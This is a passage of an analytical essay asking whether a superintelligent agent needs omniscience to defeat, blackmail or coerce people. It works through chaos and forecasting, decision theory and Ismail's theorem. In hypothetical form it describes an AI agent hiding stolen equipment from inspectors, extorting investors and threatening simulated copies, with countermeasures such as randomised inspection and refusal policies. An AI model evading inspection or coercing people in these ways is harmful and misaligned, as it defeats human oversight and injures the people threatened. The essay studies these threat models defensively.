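In their 2023 essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson dispute the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in virtually every domain. They allow a superintelligence any amount of computing power and memory, as long as it obeys the laws of physics. It may still have little room to outperform people if a task is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that not even a superintelligence could do it well. AI Impacts gives noughts and crosses as an example of an easy task and pinball as a hard one, with chess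 in between.

In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend a forecast by only about four bounces. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is similarly unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But they say many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room for better performance.

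AI Impacts summarises a stronger argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, that intelligence matters most for short-term goals and people with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligent AI. Their evidence included Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts the conclusion, partly because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. The Swedish data could also just mean that chief executives need charisma.

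*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to arguments from chaos on the grounds that if chaos made planning useless, people couldn't plan either. Chaos would keep a superintelligent agent near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in the world, which would be very hard to show.

An agent can also avoid or control what it can't predict. According to a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, professional players score mostly in the parts of the table where the ball is predictable, and their scores have almost no upper limit. A double pendulum can move chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright.

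There is also evidence that most people forecast less accurately than is possible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a tournament in which the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. After the first year, the superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25 and the others 0.37, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Even the superforecasters were far from perfect foresight, since a forecaster would get their score by giving the outcome that occurred a probability of about 65 per cent every time. The equivalent probability for the others is about 57 per cent.

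### What the argument needs from the predictor

If the agent is omniscient, the first step is true by definition, but the second doesn't follow from it. An omniscient player of noughts and crosses knows every move a competent opponent will make but still can't do better than a draw. Similarly, Sam couldn't get at the pears even though he knew that Nora was on guard. Whether people have a response as reliable as Nora's depends on what the agent can do, which isn't determined by its foresight alone.

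A perfect simulator would be most dangerous to one person in a closed room, because it would control most of what she sees and hears and wouldn't have to guess her inputs. AI Impacts describes how it could manipulate her by trying many messages on a copy of her and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts points out that this method is impossible if nobody can emulate a brain, and suggests looking at how well people can brainwash each other for a rough idea of the upper limit on manipulation.

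People acting against the agent from outside the room could make their choices at random. Suppose the agent hides stolen equipment in one of ten warehouses and can move it every week, while inspectors visit one warehouse a week. An omniscient agent always avoids them. If the inspectors roll a ten-sided die just before each visit, an agent that can't foresee the roll has a one in ten chance of losing the equipment each week. Over 20 weeks, the inspectors have an 88 per cent chance of finding it.

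If the people searching the warehouses choose where to look by habit, a bounded predictor might do nearly as well as an omniscient one. Suppose that each week it can identify a warehouse they have a 99 per cent chance of skipping, and the equipment is hidden there. They then have only an 18 per cent chance of finding the equipment within 20 weeks.

So the claim that no response could work is false if the agent can't foresee the die. But the agent may not need every response to fail. If it needs the equipment for only a week, it succeeds nine times in ten even against inspectors who use the die.

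Long plans have a similar problem. A plan with 30 steps, each depending on a forecast that is right 95 per cent of the time, works only 21 per cent of the time if one wrong forecast ruins it. If the agent can see the result of each step and retry each failed step once, the plan works 93 per cent of the time. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do daily. An agent that has to keep intervening also gives people more chances to notice it.

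A superintelligent agent could therefore probably win without omniscience if it had better options than people and could correct its mistakes. Chess engines already beat people without predicting their moves. But an agent without omniscience can't rely on starting a long chain of events and then leaving it alone, and it can't be sure of defeating every response.

### Blackmail that depends on predicting the victim

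In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, mentioned earlier alongside the division game, the predictor is a human researcher and the victim is an AI. The researcher's virus would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the AI can stop it by paying him $100 million.

Now reverse the roles, so that a superintelligent agent threatens a wealthy investor with the same virus. The agent releases it only if it forecasts that she will pay. Suppose its forecast is right with probability p, whether she is someone who pays or someone who refuses. In millions of dollars, the two policies cost her on average

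$$C(\text{pay}) = 100p, \qquad C(\text{refuse}) = 150(1-p)$$

If she is a refuser, she faces the threat only when the agent has misjudged her, but then she loses the full 150. Refusing costs less when

$$150(1-p) < 100p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.6$$

| Accuracy p | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

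The agent could demand less. With damage D and demand d, refusing is cheaper when the agent's accuracy p is above D/(D + d). An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time could get at most about $16.7 million from a victim who compares the policies of paying and refusing. At 99 per cent accuracy it could get about $1.5 million, and an omniscient agent could get nothing. Better prediction makes this kind of blackmail less profitable, as long as the victim would refuse.

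Refusing is worthwhile only if her policy also affects the forecast. A bounded predictor might know only that most investors pay, and so threaten all of them. Refusing would then cost her 150, while paying would cost her 100. She should adopt a policy of refusing only if it makes her less than two thirds as likely to be threatened as a policy of paying would.

She benefits if other people refuse to pay, because the agent loses 150 too whenever it threatens someone who won't. The agent breaks even on its threats at an accuracy of 0.6 if half of all investors would pay, but it needs an accuracy of about 0.93 if only one in ten would.

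Randomizing can protect her against a perfect simulator but not against an omniscient predictor. Suppose she decides by a random draw after the agent has copied her, and refuses slightly more than 40 per cent of the time. The simulator knows only these odds, and threatening her would lose it money on average, so it leaves her alone. An omniscient agent would threaten her exactly when the draw will result in her paying, which would cost her nearly 60 on average. Against that agent, she should refuse every time.

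All this assumes that carrying out the threat hurts the agent. An agent that threatens to publish her private letters may lose nothing by publishing them. It could then threaten everyone without forecasting anything, and a policy of refusing wouldn't protect her. It could also commit itself to carrying out its threats before she settles on a policy, as in the commitment races.

### Old records and bad news

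Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder case, which they call retro blackmail. The researcher gets a copy of the program's original code, and the program can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. It should rewrite itself to refuse, since he could predict this from the original code.

A program that reasons causally won't rewrite itself to refuse payment, just as it wouldn't one-box for a Newcomb predictor that had already copied its code. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite, because if the virus is coming anyway, refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. A person is in a similar position if an agent has read her old emails and concluded that she gives in to threats. If she reasons causally, resolving today to refuse will seem pointless to her, even if the emails also show that she is the sort of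 person who would make that resolution.

In another of their cases, the blackmailer doesn't threaten any harm. A trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the program would pay him $100 million. He sends his demand only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the program will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. He explains all this in the demand.

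A program that reasons evidentially pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. With a perfect predictor, this policy loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for always refusing. If the predictor is less than about 99.8 per cent accurate, however, the demand is such weak evidence of a scandal that even a program that reasons evidentially refuses to pay.

### Threats against simulated copies

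AI Impacts lists another possible threat, in which a superintelligence tells someone that it is simulating many copies of her in exactly her situation and will torture them unless they obey. She can't tell whether she is one of the copies, so she obeys.

AI Impacts replies that the agent would need copies good enough that she couldn't know which one was the original, and that chaos makes such copies hard to produce. It argues that even the best physically possible copy would stop behaving like the original within about a second, at least where her brain is chaotic. The threat may still work even though a forecast would fail, because a copy that has begun to think differently from the original still can't tell that it is a copy. The agent mainly needs a scan good enough to reproduce her memories, which is also far beyond present technology.

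A bounded predictor with no copies can send the same message. Suppose it claims to be running 999 copies of her, and she gives this a one in a thousand chance of being true. On one view of how to divide belief among copies, the probability that she is a copy is about 0.1 per cent. On the rival view, which gives more weight to possibilities that contain more copies, it is about 50 per cent, and the predictor could raise it further just by claiming to have more. Someone who accepts the second view and acts on it is easy to extort, which seems a good reason to be suspicious of the reasoning.

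If the copies exist, the blackmail argument still applies. An agent that wants obedience gains little by threatening someone whose copies all refuse. Soares and Fallenstein say that a program with a policy of refusing acts, in a sense, as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was part of the blackmailer's prediction. The same doubt gives the person threatened here a reason to refuse, because if she is a copy, her refusal may persuade the agent to leave the original alone.

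But refusing doesn't guarantee the copies' safety. The agent might torture them anyway, whether or not it is omniscient, out of malice or to frighten somebody else.

### A theorem about superhuman machines

Some people have argued that prediction could fail to the point where no machine counts as superhuman. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, imagines a human and a machine playing two-player games in which each can see all the moves made so far. One player outperforms the other if she has a higher average payoff when they play both roles equally often. He makes four assumptions:

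- A superhuman machine exists. It outperforms the human in at least one game, she never outperforms it in any game, and human experts never judge its strategy to be below average.
- The human has access to the machine, meaning that at any point in any game she can read its code and take its strategy as given.
- She is rational, so she picks the strategy that gives her the highest payoff against the machine's.
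- She has "Freedom of the Mind". The machine can't clone her brain digitally in a way that would let it predict her decisions, even probabilistically.

His theorem is that the last three assumptions together imply that the first is false.

Ismail's proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. In a ten-turn version that fits its payoffs, a player who stops on turn t gets t + 1 and the other gets t − 1. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10.

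On turn 10, the second player would rather stop and get 11 than continue and get 10. Knowing this, the first player would rather stop on turn 9, and so on back to the start. If both reason like this, the first player stops at once and gets 2, and the second gets 0. Experiments have repeatedly found that people mostly keep going for a while in games like this, and so earn much more.

The proof then goes as follows:

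1. If the machine usually stops at once, it does worse than ordinary people, so it isn't superhuman. It must therefore continue on the first turn at least a quarter of the time.
2. The human reads its strategy and plays a best response. For example, if it moves first and plans to stop on turn 9, she stops on turn 8 and gets 9, while it gets 7.
3. The machine can't predict her, so it can't adjust its plan.
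4. She therefore outperforms it, which contradicts the first assumption.

The last step seems to have a gap if the machine randomises. Suppose it always continues on its first two turns and then stops with probability 0.6 on each later turn, and she knows these odds. If the machine moves first, she can stop on turn 6 and get 7. If she continues, she gets 6 with probability 0.6 and can otherwise get at least 9, for an average of at least 7.20. So she continues, and the same reasoning applies each time until the last turn. She averages 5.31 and the machine 7.06 when the machine moves first. When she moves first, she averages 6.31 and the machine 8.06.

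She is playing rationally by Ismail's definition and has read the machine's strategy, but it still outperforms her. She could get ahead of it by stopping early, but only by accepting a lower payoff. If she could also foresee the result of its randomising, she could always stop just before it does and finish 2 ahead. So, at least with these payoffs, the proof requires her to have access to the machine's coin tosses as well as its strategy, though it might not in a different game.

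### Later versions, and which assumption fails

Ismail's *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), as revised in November 2023, replaces Freedom of the Mind with "Strategic Unpredictability", which requires only that the machine can't predict the human's strategy perfectly. It also replaces the experts' judgement with an average. If people have played a game n times, and the two players got u₁ and u₂ in the jth game, the average is

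$$\mu(G)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(u_1^j+u_2^j\right)$$

For every game, there must be some human strategy against which the machine gets at least this much. Ismail says that the four assumptions are inconsistent together but that any three of them are consistent. The published version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (2024), keeps that result.

An omniscient machine violates both Freedom of the Mind and Strategic Unpredictability, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the ten-turn game, the machine's omniscience can benefit the human. Suppose the machine moves first and the human would never stop. The machine foresees this and never stops either, so it gets 12 and she gets 10. If she would stop on turn 10, the machine stops on turn 9 and she gets 8. The machine gets more than she does in both cases, but she gets far more than the 0 she would get if both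 sides reasoned backwards from the end.

A perfect simulator also violates both assumptions if she decides deterministically. If she decides by tossing a coin after it copies her, it can't predict her perfectly, so the 2023 assumption holds. The 2022 assumption still fails, because it rules out cloning her brain even to learn the probability of each choice.

A bounded predictor that doesn't copy her brain doesn't undermine either version. A superhuman machine of that kind could exist only if she lacked access to it or was less than fully rational. Both seem likely. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. She might get around that by running a copy of the machine and watching it, but she would still have to work out a best response. Ismail compares access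 to using a chess engine during a game. A player who copied the engine's moves would play about as well as the engine, which isn't enough to outperform it. Access can still help a weaker player, as it helped the adversary that beat KataGo.

Ismail's policy proposals follow from the assumptions. In 2022 he recommended strict regulation of digital brain cloning and wide access to research on superhuman AI. In the 2023 version he recommends controlling access to certain human data and giving selected researchers access to the machines. Forecasting individuals is already common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* mentions a list of about 50 cases where machine learning is used to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk, and make decisions about them. These forecasts are far from perfect, so they don't violate the 2023 assumption.

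The theorem also implies less about danger than its conclusion suggests. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) reports that a general AI "cannot exist" if the human player meets the three conditions. In Ismail's sense, a machine is not superhuman if a human outperforms it in even one game, so a machine that fails this test by losing at the centipede game could still beat the human player at everything that matters to her.

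In the same article, Ismail said that AI systems had reached superhuman performance only in zero-sum games. The persuasion experiments suggest that this is no longer true. *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game*, an experiment registered in December 2025, may show how people play the game against a program.

| Argument | Omniscient predictor | Perfect simulator | Bounded predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
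| A superintelligent agent would defeat every human response | Fails if people have a response that works even when foreseen | Also fails if they can protect themselves by tossing a coin after the copying | Fails for "every response", but the agent could still defeat most of them |
| It could blackmail people by predicting who will pay | Fails against a firm refuser if carrying out the threat is costly | Also fails against someone who refuses more than 40% of the time at random | Can work if accuracy is below 0.6 or the forecast ignores her policy |
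| It could make people obey by threatening their simulated copies | Gains little from a firm refuser, but could still harm the copies | The same | Can only bluff if it has no copies |
| A human with access, rationality and unpredictability rules out a superhuman machine | Doesn't apply, because she is predictable | The 2023 version applies if she tosses a coin after the copying | Applies only if she can read the machine's strategy and find the best response, and the 2022 proof has a gap |
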